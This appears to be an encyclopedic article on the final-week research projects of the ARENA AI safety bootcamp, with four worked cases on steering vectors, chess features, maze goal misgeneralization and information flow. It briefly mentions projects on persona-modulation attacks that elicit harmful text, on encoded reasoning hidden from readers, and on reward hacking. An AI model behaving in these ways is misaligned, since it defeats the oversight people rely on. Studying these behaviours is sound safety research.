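# ARENA capstone projects: one-week research by participants in an AI safety bootcamp

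## What the final week of ARENA asks for

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a full-time bootcamp in London that teaches machine learning engineering to people who want to work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It lasts four or five weeks, and in the final week participants move from set exercises to a small research project of their own, called the capstone project. Since 2024 the bootcamp has been held at LISA, the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office shared by safety organisations, training programmes and independent researchers. MATS, a longer mentored research programme that some ARENA alumni go on to join, has used the same office.

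ARENA numbers its editions 1.0, 2.0 and so on. After most editions, the organisers publish an impact report based mainly on surveys of participants.

| Edition | Dates | Participants | Time for the final project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | | 5 full-time | |
| 2.0 | 22 May–30 June 2023 | | 6 days (planned) |
| 3.0 | 8 January–2 February 2024 (planned) | 11 | 5 days (planned, for replicating a paper) |
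| 4.0 | 2 September–4 October 2024 | 33 | 30 September–4 October |
| 5.0 | 28 April–30 May 2025 | 28 | 26–30 May |
| 6.0 | 1 September–3 October 2025 | 27 | 29 September–3 October |
| 7.0 | 5 January–6 February 2026 | 29 | 2–6 February |
| 8.0 | 25 May–26 June 2026 | 26 | 22–26 June |
| 9.0 | 5 October–6 November 2026 (planned) | about 30 (planned) | 1 week (planned) |

The ninth edition has very probably run. Its announced dates have passed, and *My Experience Self-Studying The ARENA Program* (Zhang, 2026) already linked to a call for applicants to 10.0 on 30 November. The best guide to the size of the 2.0 group is the exit survey, which sixteen people answered.

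### Who attends, and what they learn first

In its call for 9.0, ARENA looks for people who care about AI safety, code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. Applicants fill in a form, take a coding test and have an interview. ARENA pays for travel, housing and meals but offers no stipend. It received 571 applications for 8.0, up from roughly 370 for 7.0. The 8.0 cohort started with 27 participants, one of whom left partway through. Twelve of the 26 who finished held a doctorate or were working towards one, and eight came from jobs or fellowships in AI safety. By contrast, ARENA described the previous cohort as having a large proportion of mid-career software engineers hoping to change fields.

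ARENA, which does not consider itself an entry-level programme, selects people with a solid technical base who lack some of the specialised skills that safety research needs. A typical capstone team can therefore program well but has only a few weeks' practice in the methods it will use.

Those weeks follow a fixed order. An optional opening week covers the basics of building and training neural networks in PyTorch, the standard Python library for this, and how backpropagation determines which way to adjust a network's internal settings. Two ARENA 8.0 participants skipped that week.

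The next week covers transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Participants build a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from scratch, then study mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. This work uses activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. A steering vector is a fixed vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features, which may be easier to interpret. MELBO, short for "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors", is a method for finding steering vectors without specifying the behaviour in advance. A team from ARENA 4.0 worked on it for their capstone.

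The third week is on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and it ends with the techniques developers use to tune language models on human preferences. The last taught week covers evals, which are tests of what a language model can do or tends to do. Participants write a multiple-choice benchmark, build agents (language models that can take actions with software tools) and test them with Inspect, a library from the UK's AI Security Institute. They can also study AI control, which concerns safeguards that should hold even if a model is working against its users. Evals came before reinforcement learning in 4.0, and ARENA swapped the two for 5.0. The participants in 8.0 finished the course as competent newcomers, rating themselves a little over 6 out of 10 in interpretability, 6 in reinforcement learning and 7.3 in evals.

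A taught day usually starts with a lecture. Participants then work through exercises in pairs, with teaching assistants (TAs) on hand; in ARENA 8.0 they could call one through Slack. Many of the exercises are small replications, which repeat a published result, often on a different or smaller model. One long-standing exercise follows a study of indirect object identification, in which researchers traced the parts of GPT-2 that complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name "Mary". A newer chapter, *Alignment Science*, takes participants through several recent papers in the same way and has them build a small version of Petri, a tool in which one AI system probes another for bad behaviour. By the time the capstone starts, participants have repeated several pieces of research, but mostly by following steps laid out for them rather than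 deciding on the steps themselves.

### The brief

In its call for 9.0, ARENA briefly describes the capstone as a one-week research project that should draw on the skills of the earlier weeks and on the course's replication tutorials. It promises participants "guidance and mentorship". ARENA used the same text for 7.0 and as early as the call for 4.0.

In the call's example, a participant who has learned how researchers traced indirect object identification might apply the same method to another circuit, a group of components that together carry out one task inside a model. Or they might try to improve path patching, which replaces the signal passing along one route through a network with the signal from a different input and measures how much the output changes. Both suggestions start from a method the participant has already used and change one thing about it. The call also links to capstones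 from earlier editions.

The wording was looser at first. For 2.0, ARENA invited participants to "dig into something related to the course" and mentioned experiments, large implementations and paper replications as options for independent work, alone or in a group. The call for 3.0 listed "paper replications rather than capstone projects" among the main differences from the previous edition. ARENA told applicants that they would each choose a paper related to the course, replicate its results and possibly extend them. It would also accept other well-scoped projects that participants were excited about.

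The capstone returned with ARENA 4.0, but applicants can still read, in a question-and-answer section near the end of the 9.0 call, that they will choose a research paper and replicate it in the last week. The wording is the same as in the 3.0 call. It looks like text that nobody removed, but it is still part of what ARENA tells applicants, so participants can cite the official brief whether they repeat a known result or try a new idea. Participants and organisers have not always agreed on which of these the week is for.

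ARENA explained the purpose of capstones most fully in its report on 4.0. It wanted participants to consolidate what they had learned, go deeper into an area of technical safety that interested them, and get "a taste of what real AI safety research looks like". ARENA did not list a finished contribution to the field as a goal, but the organisers thought many of the 4.0 projects had the potential to be published, and they planned to support them with more feedback and introductions to collaborators.

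The amount of mentorship provided under this promise has probably varied. In their impact report on ARENA 2.0, O'Rourke and McDougall credited outside mentors on three of the four capstones they singled out. Most participants in that edition also spoke individually with the researcher Joseph Bloom about their projects and independent research in general. Supervision by the TAs is the only form of support named in the later calls.

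ARENA's calls for 2.0, 3.0, 7.0 and 9.0 set no team size and do not require a public write-up. Some teams choose to post one on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, two online forums where much informal safety research appears. The public record therefore leans towards people who had something they wanted to show, or who had the energy to write after five intensive weeks, and is not a representative sample of all capstones.

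### The working week

The project has been scheduled for five working days, Monday to Friday, since ARENA 3.0. In 2.0 it had six, as ARENA had announced, and the taught chapters took up the other 24 of the 30 weekdays. The call also mentioned the possibility of continuing past the end date.

In its early calls, ARENA described a normal day as roughly nine to five, with more flexible hours during open-ended projects, no compulsory weekends and an office open around the clock. Five such days come to about 40 hours per person. In that time, a team has to choose a question, get the code working, run the experiments and interpret the results. Teams from ARENA 4.0 and 6.0 reported having four or five days. Baroni and Baker (2025) reported five in *ARENA 6.0 Capstone* and listed insufficient time among the reasons their project fell short of its aim.

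The project also shares the week with careers events. ARENA added these in 5.0 because participants in 4.0 had found the end of the programme somewhat abrupt. The 5.0 edition had three talks with time for questions, from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, and from Joseph Bloom and Shannon Yang of the UK's AI Security Institute. Participants could also book individual conversations with alumni who now work in the field. There were four talks in 6.0 and two each in 7.0 and 8.0, and the alumni conversations continued throughout.

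ARENA presents all this as something for participants to do when they are not working on their capstones, but the week leaves little such time. Participants with no job lined up also have the most reason to attend the talks at this point. The talks probably take hours rather than days from the project, but even half a day is a tenth of the time available. ARENA 8.0 partly made up for this with a separate hackathon, which gave participants a second chance to run a self-contained project.

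### How a project is judged

ARENA does not mark capstones, as far as its publications show. The organisers O'Rourke and McDougall have said that a successful capstone would show that participants understood the material deeply enough to work on it unsupervised. This is a test of the participants more than of their results, so a project could pass even if its main experiment failed.

They thought that the 2.0 capstones had greatly exceeded their expectations. The four they named were a study of how a maze-solving network comes to pursue the wrong goal, an analysis of how information moves through a language model during long prompts, an automated attack that gets models to adopt a persona and then produce harmful text, and a search for "truth directions" in the activations of GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2. But this was the organisers' own impression, and most of their other evidence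 on what participants had learned came from the participants themselves. O'Rourke and McDougall saw the weakness. They wrote that ARENA should have more standardised requirements for how participants report on their capstones, and that in future they would want a way to evaluate each project on five points:

- depth of understanding
- originality
- collaboration and organisation within the team
- clarity of communication and of the explanation of results, along with replicability
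- research engineering skill and good practice in code

The list is sensible, and unusual in that only one of its five criteria, originality, rewards novelty. A careful replication with clean code and an honest account of what went wrong could do well on the other four. None of the five covers whether the findings would matter to anyone working on AI safety.

There is no sign that ARENA adopted it. The next edition replaced capstones with paper replications, which a team can check by comparing its numbers with the published ones. Open-ended projects returned in 4.0, but without the five points. In its reports on 4.0, 5.0, 6.0 and 8.0, ARENA mentions no scoring scheme and no standard form for reporting on a capstone. It assesses the bootcamp as a whole, on whether it attracted good participants, taught them skills, brought them into the safety community and advanced their careers. For this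 it relies mostly on participant surveys. Since 5.0 it has also issued a LinkedIn certification for completing the programme.

TAs may well apply their own standards in conversation, and a good TA's doubts about a result are more useful to a beginner than a score out of ten. But several participants in ARENA 8.0 asked for clearer guidance on what separates a strong eval from a weak one, including how to think about statistical significance and baselines (the simple comparisons that show whether a result is better than nothing). They were commenting on the evals week, but a team running its own experiment faces the same questions within days.

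The closest thing ARENA has to a published standard for capstones is the set of past projects it chooses to show. Its report on ARENA 4.0 linked to two that had particularly impressed the organisers, and its calls for applicants point to earlier projects. New participants can see from these what a good week's work looks like, but they have to work out for themselves which qualities led ARENA to choose these projects.

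## Choosing a topic that fits in a week

At least nine past capstones can be identified from public information, and most are about what happens inside a neural network. O'Rourke and McDougall described four from ARENA 2.0. ARENA linked to two more in its report on 4.0. In *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, two participants repeated MELBO on a small language model. Kutasov and Steinberg's *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT* is about a network that plays chess.

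The other three come from participants' own posts. Joseph Bloom's *Decision Transformer Interpretability* studied a type of transformer that solves reinforcement learning tasks. He was mentoring capstones by ARENA 2.0, so his own was probably from 1.0. Baroni and Baker's 6.0 project studied encoded reasoning, in which a model writes out its thinking in a way that hides part of it from readers. *Investigating Encoded Reasoning in LLMs* studied the same problem in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were new when ARENA 7.0 began.

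| Edition | Project | Topic | Kind | Public write-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (probably) | Decision transformer interpretability | Interpretability | New question | Yes |
| 2.0 | Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network | Interpretability | Extension | Yes |
| 2.0 | Understanding the information flow inside large language models | Interpretability | New question | Yes |
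| 2.0 | Automated persona-modulation attacks on LLMs | Attacks on safeguards | Extension | No link in the organisers' report |
| 2.0 | Probing model activations for truthfulness | Interpretability | Replication on another model | No link in the organisers' report |
| 4.0 | Hyperparameter tuning for MELBO and replication on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Steering vectors | Replication on another model | Yes |
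| 4.0 | Interpretability of SAE features representing check in ChessGPT | Interpretability | Extension | Yes |
| 6.0 | Model organism of encoded reasoning | Encoded reasoning | New question | Yes |
| 7.0 (probably) | Investigating encoded reasoning in LLMs | Encoded reasoning | New question, with a partial replication | Yes |

The project-type labels are approximate. Six of the nine projects examine or alter a model's activations, two are about encoded reasoning, and one is about bypassing a model's safeguards, so none is mainly an eval.

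The table covers only projects that somebody published or reported, so it cannot give the true shares. Editions 4.0 to 8.0 had 143 participants. If most worked in pairs, as at least three of the four known teams from those editions did, they completed about 70 projects, of which the table includes four. It includes none from 3.0, 5.0 or 8.0, and evals projects may well be among those missing. The 2.0 entries are further biased because they are the projects that particularly impressed the organisers, and McDougall himself went into interpretability research after that edition.

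### Making the question small enough

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, by a former participant and TA, suggests replacing the taught weeks with a series of one-week research sprints. One commenter replied that organisers would then have to supply very specific projects of about 20 to 30 hours, with concrete goals, or participants would feel lost. That length is realistic for a capstone too, since the proposal estimates that a taught day at ARENA includes roughly five and a half to six and a half hours of work, excluding lectures and breaks, or about 30 hours a week. Capstone teams have just finished the exercises, but they also have to spend some of those hours finding a question.

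One solution is to repeat a known method on a different model. The MELBO team wrote that they "needed to scope it very tightly" and saw replication as a straightforward way for newcomers to contribute something useful. They could start from the original code and compare their results with the published examples. Even so, they had to retune the method for the smaller model, and they left out part of the original study. In a comment that appears to be about this project, Bloom said the team had achieved a good outcome for a week by getting some results, publishing them and connecting them with existing literature.

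The 2.0 project on truthfulness took the same approach. It borrowed from inference-time intervention, a method in which researchers first train probes, simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. A successful probe gives a "truth direction", along which the activations for true and false statements separate. The researchers then push the activations in that direction while the model is answering, to try to make its answers more truthful. The ARENA team used these methods to study truth directions in GPT2-XL, with test data from TQA, presumably TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions.

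O'Rourke and McDougall gave no result for this project, the only one of their four for which they named no mentor. A published method can partly make up for the lack of a mentor by providing steps to follow. But a failed replication on a different model is hard to interpret. If a probe found no truth direction in GPT2-XL, the method might have failed, the code might have had a bug, or the model, which was weak by 2023 standards, might not have encoded the answers. A success would also need checking, because a probe can detect something that only correlates with truth, such as a style of phrasing.

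Participants can also apply an exercise from the course to a new case, as in ARENA's example of indirect object identification. The team has already used the tools and seen what a good result looks like. But nobody has worked out the answer for the new case, and there may be no tidy circuit to find. A team could spend most of the week unsure whether its code is wrong or the model has no such circuit.

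Kutasov and Steinberg had some protection against this. They started from a paper in which Adam Karvonen had already trained sparse autoencoders on a chess-playing network, and they narrowed their question to a single concept, whether a king is in check. Karvonen answered questions and helped them debug early in the week. They still warned readers that they might have missed bugs.

Other participants got their question from a mentor. Bloom started on decision transformers because Paul Colognese suggested it, and they later mentored the maze project in 2.0 together. A mentor may know which questions are open and which have already taken someone a month, and this can save a beginner more time than good code can. However, experienced researchers tend to suggest questions from their own research, which may be far too big for a week. Several 2.0 participants kept working on their capstones long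 after the programme ended, which is a good sign for the projects but also suggests that a week was only enough to begin them. The participant also takes on the mentor's view of what matters, so if most of the available mentors work on interpretability, most of the projects will be on interpretability too.

Starting from a new question without any of these supports is the riskiest choice. Baroni and Baker tried to train a model to encode its reasoning using reinforcement learning, which neither had used on a substantial project before. They began with the full version of the task, which they later called "probably a mistake". The model had to write more than a thousand tokens (word fragments) before it received any reward, and the reward was usually zero, so it was hard to tell a broken setup from a slow one. They made progress after breaking the problem into simpler pieces, but ran out of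 time on Friday. They concluded that reinforcement learning with such rare rewards is poorly suited to one-week sprints. *Investigating Encoded Reasoning in LLMs* reduced this risk by doing part of the work through prompting existing models, which requires no training. It therefore had results on the topic even though its reinforcement learning experiments did not produce true encoded reasoning.

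Whether Baroni and Baker chose badly depends on what the week is for. They wrote that they had used reinforcement learning mainly to learn it, and that the objective was secondary. Their project received an honourable mention among the 6.0 capstones, so whoever compared the projects, at least informally, did not hold the missed goal against them.

### The dispute over interpretability

The purpose of capstones came up in a 2023 public argument about the essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. Some people worried that interpretability was drawing people away from other kinds of safety research, and cited ARENA as an example. A bootcamp whose newcomers mostly choose interpretability for their first project could well add to the problem.

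Callum McDougall, who had just run ARENA 2.0, objected strongly, saying that the primary purpose of capstones was to give people engineering skills and experience of group projects, not to turn them into safety researchers or produce impressive results. The initial idea had not been to push for safety-specific projects. He said many participants gravitated towards interpretability because they spent a lot of time around researchers doing interesting work in it, and because it seemed a good way to try out safety research while improving their engineering.

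McDougall also noted that, according to their survey answers, some participants had become more positive about interpretability and others less so, while their views of technical safety research as a whole had improved more uniformly. He added that he had chosen interpretability over a career in finance, not over another kind of safety research.

These answers are relevant but don't settle whether interpretability displaces other work. That depends on what participants would have done otherwise, and a change in somebody's opinion of a field is weak evidence about that. McDougall's own case shows that interpretability can bring in people who would not have worked on safety, but it is one case. The 2.0 exit survey supports him better. One of the most common changes in career plans was a greater interest in governance, which O'Rourke and McDougall had not expected. This suggests that any push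 towards interpretability was not very effective.

His account of the purpose is harder to reconcile with the 2.0 report, which he co-wrote. One of the programme's three goals was to help participants form their own views about different approaches to alignment, and the report describes capstones as contributing to this by letting participants see how well theories work in practice. In the exit survey, twelve of the fifteen who answered also agreed that the capstone had given them a clearer idea of independent research and prepared them for it. Almost any topic will do for learning to write and debug research code with a partner. But if the week is also meant to inform people's choice of research area, it matters a good deal whether most of them try the same one.

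The two sides disagreed less about the balance of the course than the tone of their exchange suggests. McDougall granted that one could argue ARENA had focused too much on interpretability. In the 2.0 report, he and O'Rourke wrote that the course "could be a lot more balanced". Transformers and interpretability had taken up eight of the 24 taught days and general machine learning most of the rest, which left little room for other areas of safety research.

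They had practical reasons for this. Interpretability gives quick feedback, needs little prior knowledge or computing power, and has many open problems, all of which help in a one-week project too. But they also thought interpretability was popular with new researchers partly because programmes like ARENA had produced so much teaching material on it. This makes the course a cause of the drift, alongside the people participants spent time with, and one that ARENA can address.

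### Did the topics change with the course?

ARENA did broaden the course, starting with the evals week in 4.0. The two known projects from that edition are both about model internals, even though the cohort had spent the two weeks before the capstone on evals and reinforcement learning. This suggests that participants weren't simply choosing from what they had been taught. The new week may not have made evals appealing. The 12 of 33 participants who filled in a feedback form on it gave it 4.9 out of 7 for enjoyment, and their most common complaint was bugs in the code.

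Six of the seven known projects up to ARENA 4.0 were about model internals, but neither of the two later ones is. Both study whether people can rely on the reasoning that a model writes down, which is a concern of AI control, and both use reinforcement learning. This fits a shift in topics, but two projects out of dozens could easily be chance. Reasoning models had also become much more important by then, so participants might have turned to the subject whatever ARENA taught. Capstones can also inspire one another. For example, *Investigating Encoded Reasoning in LLMs* describes a planned follow-up based on an earlier ARENA project.

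ARENA added the alignment science material and the new AI control exercises only in 8.0, and it named no capstones in its report on that edition. The surveys are an indirect clue, because ARENA asked participants to pick their favourite part of the programme.

| Favourite part | 5.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 15 | 9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 6 | 5 | 8 |
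| Evals | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Capstone (with careers in 8.0) | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 28 | 29 | 26 |

Interpretability got more votes than any other taught topic every time, though only by one vote in 8.0. Evals never got more than four. A team with a free choice will probably lean towards what it enjoyed, although enjoying a week of exercises is not the same as wanting to do a project on the subject. Lack of skill does not seem to be what keeps participants from choosing evals, because those in 8.0 rated themselves higher in evals than in interpretability or reinforcement learning. They complained, however, that the evals exercises gave less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track. That is a serious drawback in a five-day project, so teams have a sensible reason to prefer interpretability, whatever they think of its importance.

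Some participants are interested in other subjects. One ARENA 8.0 participant asked whether the program should put less emphasis on interpretability as the industry's priorities change. The topics participants most often wanted added included red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), more on AI control, and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check). O'Rourke and McDougall had already planned in 2023 to give scalable oversight more attention, especially through the final projects.

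## How the projects were done: four worked cases

Four of the public write-ups, two from ARENA 2.0 and two from 4.0, are detailed enough to follow from question to result. In each project, the participants changed something inside a trained network and observed the effect on its output, so these cases are a poor guide to how a week on evals or reinforcement learning goes.

### Steering vectors in a small Llama model

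In MELBO, which *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* introduced, a program adds a vector θ to the activations at an early layer of the model and measures how far the activations at a later layer move from their usual values. It then adjusts θ to make this movement as large as possible, while keeping the length of θ fixed at a number R. For a single prompt, it tries to maximise

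Σₜ ‖Zₜ(θ) − Zₜ(0)‖ᵖ, with ‖θ‖ = R

Here Zₜ(θ) stands for the later layer's activations at token t with the vector added, and Zₜ(0) for the same activations without it. The exponent p is normally 2, and a higher value favours vectors that have a large effect on only a few tokens. Each search starts from a random vector and climbs to a local maximum, so repeated searches can find different vectors. The formula doesn't measure behaviour, so somebody has to read the model's output with each vector added to find out what the vector does.

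The effect depends heavily on R, the vector's length. A short vector barely changes the answer, and a very long one turns it into gibberish. The method's inventor had worried that no length in between would be useful, but found a "Goldilocks" value for most of the examples. Random vectors of the same length typically did little more than rephrase the model's normal answer, which suggests that the search finds directions the model uses.

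*ARENA4.0 Capstone* was a four-day project to get this working on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model with about a billion parameters. The team trained 128 vectors on a single prompt, adding each one about a quarter of the way through the model's layers and measuring its effect about three quarters of the way through. These layers worked well, but finding a good R took longer.

Some of the vectors had clear effects. Three made the model switch to Vietnamese, German and Chinese. With the German vector, the model answered a question about how many legs a dog has with "Die ein Hund 4. Legs haben", which is only partly German. Two others made it respond like a crisis line. When the team asked for a joke, it replied "I'm here to listen", and when they asked for the nearest airport, it described itself as a US crisis hotline. The team suspected that Meta had deliberately trained the model to do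 this, because the replies gave the names and phone numbers of mental health organisations.

The crisis-line vectors are good evidence that the method worked, since they changed answers to questions unrelated to the training prompt. But the team did not report how many of the 128 vectors had interesting effects. They warned that MELBO can produce many meaningless vectors and suggested automating the filtering and labelling. They failed to find a counterpart to a Minecraft vector from the original study.

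To choose R more systematically, the team repeated the experiment at many values of R and plotted two scores, coherence and diversity. To measure coherence, they used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether each output was comprehensible. To measure diversity, they converted the outputs into sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and compared the embeddings of outputs from different vectors.

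The diversity score peaked at an R of 0.7 or 0.75 (they gave both figures), close to the value they had already chosen by eye. Coherence began to fall after 0.55, and by about 0.9 the output was mostly nonsense. Some of the output was therefore already broken at the peak, and part of the variety there may be noise. A slightly lower R is probably better for anyone who mainly wants readable text.

A more basic problem is that the team defined the diversity score as the mean cosine similarity between outputs. This is close to 1 when the outputs' embeddings point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated, so a higher value on the graph cannot mean both more similarity and more diversity.

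If the score measured similarity between answers, it should be close to 1 at very small R. The vectors have almost no effect there, and the team used greedy sampling, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, so nearly all the answers would be the same. The reported score instead rises to a peak and drops sharply on either side.

A true diversity score, such as one minus the mean similarity, would start near zero and rise as the vectors began to steer the model in different directions. The team also told MELBO's inventor, who had suggested the sweep, that summing the variances of the embeddings instead made no apparent difference, and variance increases with diversity. The graph therefore almost certainly shows diversity, and the mistake is probably in the description rather than the calculation. The team's public code should confirm which is wrong.

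Whether the score measures diversity or similarity matters most at large R. When the team extended the sweep to R = 32, the score fell to about 0.1 once R passed 1 and stayed there. This surprised them because they had expected diversity to keep growing as the output became noisier. If the score measured similarity, 0.1 would mean that the outputs had little in common, as the team had predicted.

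If the score measures diversity, the outputs had become more alike, which is surprising. The team's explanation makes sense only in this case. They thought greedy sampling had made the model repeat itself, and they showed that their embedding model rated repetitive texts as similar. The low score at large R therefore reflects the sampling and the embeddings at least as much as the steering vectors. The peak may still be a useful guide to choosing R, but the team tested it on only one model with one pair of layers. *Deep causal transcoding*, by MELBO's inventor, later introduced a calibration procedure for choosing the length.

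In a comment, Bloom proposed several ways to continue the project. The team could search for texts that strongly activate each vector by taking the dot product of the vector with the model's activations. They could also compare their vectors with the features of a sparse autoencoder, train many more vectors, and test whether MELBO can bring out a model's hidden abilities with few resources.

### Check in ChessGPT

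Kutasov and Steinberg could check their interpretations more easily, because a computer can work out the facts of any chess position. ChessGPT reads a game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predicts the next character. For *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning* (2024), Karvonen and colleagues had trained 500 sparse autoencoders on the activations after the sixth of its eight layers. They found features that were active almost only when a particular situation was on the board (precision above 0.95).

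Kutasov and Steinberg studied 30 features that the earlier researchers had identified as perfect classifiers of whether the player to move is in check. They wanted to know whether a person could make sense of these features and whether the model used them to choose its next character. In a reply to a comment, one of the pair explained that many of these "perfect" features fire only when there is a check, but do not fire for many checks.

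Kutasov and Steinberg began by running 100 games through the model and recording where each of the autoencoder's 4,096 features was strongly active. Almost half were tied to one part of the notation, such as the full stop after a move number or the "x" that marks a capture. The earlier paper had looked only at predictions made after a full stop, so they concluded that many of the 30 features probably had no effect on those predictions.

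For each feature that did respond at the full stop, they gathered the positions that activated it most and looked for what those positions had in common. One feature seemed to detect checks from a knight, and another seemed to detect checks from a rook or queen to the side of the king. Many features had no intuitive description, and almost all of those that did had some exceptions.

They then tested whether the features affected the output by setting all 30 features to 30% of their maximum and feeding the altered activations back into the model. This raised the score for "K", the character that begins a king move, even in positions where the king was not in check. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing a feature that the model doesn't use would have had no effect.

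In their last experiment, Kutasov and Steinberg deleted the plus sign that marks a check in chess notation. The sign is redundant because the check follows from the moves, but without it the 30 features almost never fired, and the share of legal moves dropped from about 100% to 60%. Yet when they stopped a game just before a plus sign, the model predicted the sign about 97% of the time. The model could evidently detect most checks from the moves, but the 30 features depended heavily on the sign.

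A missing plus sign is also more misleading than an ordinary typo. Every check in the training data had one, so a move without it implies that the king is not in check. The model may have relied on the notation where it conflicted with the position.

All of this took five days. A team at another bootcamp, the Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford, later repeated the deletion test and got similar figures. In *Checking out models*, Yusuf reported 99.3% legal moves with the plus sign and 57.6% without it. The team then trained the model further on 10,000 games without plus signs, which raised the second figure to 92.2%. Yusuf took the original drop to mean that the model does not detect that it is in check without the sign. The 97% result makes this doubtful. The extra training may have taught the model to apply a calculation it could already do.

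### A mouse in a maze

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco et al.) describes a failure in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. One example is a network that steers a mouse through a maze towards some cheese. During training, the cheese was always in a 5-by-5 area in the top right. When the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse sometimes finds it and sometimes heads for the top right corner.

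For *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, Jan Betley looked for the part of the network behind this choice. Betley built two mazes that differed by one wall, so the mouse had to go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other, and compared the network's activations. They differed most in channel 121, one of the sets of values that the last convolutional layer computes. In rotated versions of the two mazes, the channel's values summed to more than 35 when the path to the cheese led up and to at most 10.4 otherwise.

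Betley then generated larger mazes and placed the mouse where one direction led to the cheese and another to the top right corner. The following figures cover only mazes where the values in channel 121 added up to more than 30, with 1,000 mazes in each group.

| | Cheese in the training area | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Path to the cheese led up | 99.5% | 39.1% |
| Network chose up | 99.7% | 95.1% |
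| Network chose the path to the cheese | 99.8% | 35.2% |

In both groups, the network responded to a high value by moving the mouse up. This was nearly always the right move when the cheese was in the training area, but otherwise it usually led to the corner. Betley warned that the contrast is probably exaggerated, because the mouse starts closer, on average, to cheese in the training area.

To test for cause and effect, Betley put the cheese in the bottom right corner, where going up is rarely useful, and set channel 121 to zero. The altered network found the cheese in 52% of 1,000 mazes, and the original in 40%. Only the altered network succeeded in 157 mazes, and only the original in 35, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

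The result supports Betley's claim that the channel makes the mouse go up, but somewhat indirectly, because the experiment measured how often the mouse found the cheese, not how often it moved up. Both versions still failed in 42% of the mazes, so channel 121 is only part of the problem. Channel 73 had almost the same role for moving right, and several others seemed to favour particular directions.

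Betley did not establish why these channels respond to the path to the corner. One guess was that the network first learned to go to the top right, then learned to look for cheese, and kept some of its earlier behavior. Betley had published the write-up by 21 August 2023, about seven weeks after the edition ended. It does not separate the capstone experiments from any later additions, so it is unclear how much Betley did during the final week.

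### Tracing information through a prompt

*Understanding the information flow inside large language models*, by two participants, describes a tool meant to show how a model combines information from different parts of a long text. A transformer moves information between tokens through attention, which gives each earlier token a weight. The participants set the weight between two tokens to zero and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer changed. They drew the strongest connections as arrows, green if the connection helped and red if it hurt.

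They first tried this on GPT-2 small with the sentence about Mary and John. They expected five connections, based on the earlier research on indirect object identification. Four appeared among the ten strongest, and the fifth was present but weak. They also found a red arrow from the first "John" to the end of the sentence, probably because part of the model was copying the wrong name.

Other arrows made little sense, such as one linking "When" to "and". The pair suspected a "hemorrhage", their word for an intervention that damages the model's general ability to function instead of removing one piece of information. They checked with a form of path patching that takes the replacement signal from a sentence with different names. The strange arrow disappeared, which supported their suspicion. But this gentler method needs a second prompt with exactly the same number of tokens as the first,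 which is hard to write for a long text.

They then moved to a larger open model, Pythia-2.8B, and gave it a long piece of Python code. To complete the code, the model had to work out which variable had the type that a function required. The prompt had more than 560 tokens, so there were over 150,000 pairs of tokens to test. They computed the full graph once, using the cruder method, and advised others not to because of the compute it required.

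The graph was confusing, but it had clusters around the definitions of the right function and the right variable. When the pair grouped the tokens by line, the strongest connections ran from these definitions to the place where the model had to answer. They also found a strong link from an irrelevant function, which they could not explain.

They proposed two hypotheses. The first is that information in long prompts may be spread over many tokens, so that no single token matters much. The second is that information about a unit, such as a function definition, may collect near the end of that unit before the model copies it to where it is needed. Both are plausible, but the evidence comes largely from one prompt. Removing tokens one at a time also cannot show whether information is spread thinly across many tokens or held in full by each of several.

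The pair did the practical work in one week and acknowledged that it lacked formal rigour. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) later described a much more efficient way to draw graphs of this kind, which needs only one run of the model and no specially designed prompts.

### What went wrong, and how it showed

Baroni and Baker said their 6.0 project fell short because of reward hacking (the model earning reward in unintended ways), sparse rewards, lack of time and inexperience. The experiments in the other four projects all worked, and the main difficulty was interpreting the results.

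Interventions often did more than the participants intended. Kutasov and Steinberg's change to the check features raised the score for "K", but also for characters that cannot come next in the notation. They thought this was because some of the features also signal a different place in the text. Betley tried setting 16 channels to zero at once, then noted that this made little sense for some of them. Channel 7, for example, normally ranges from about 20 to 55, so the rest of the network never normally receives a zero from it. A network's behaviour in such a state is weak evidence of how it normally works.

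Some useful comparisons were missing too. Kutasov and Steinberg argued that 60% legal moves was better than the model would manage by ignoring the check, but they did not calculate how often it would move legally in that case. The MELBO team reported no test with random vectors, although the method's inventor had discussed one. Betley did not report the effect of zeroing a channel unrelated to direction. These would probably have been small additions, since the code was already running.

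Participants could most easily catch mistakes when they knew the right answer in advance. The information-flow pair could recognise suspicious arrows because they knew from earlier research which ones to expect, and a chess program can count illegal moves. The MELBO team had to rely on their own reading of the outputs and on GPT-4o-mini's judgement of whether the text was comprehensible, and neither would reveal a mislabelled graph.

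## What came of the projects: papers, jobs and the case for more time

One of the nine known capstones almost certainly became a research paper. Most of the others were published only as posts on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, though some of the participants who wrote them moved on to other research or to jobs in AI safety.

### Papers

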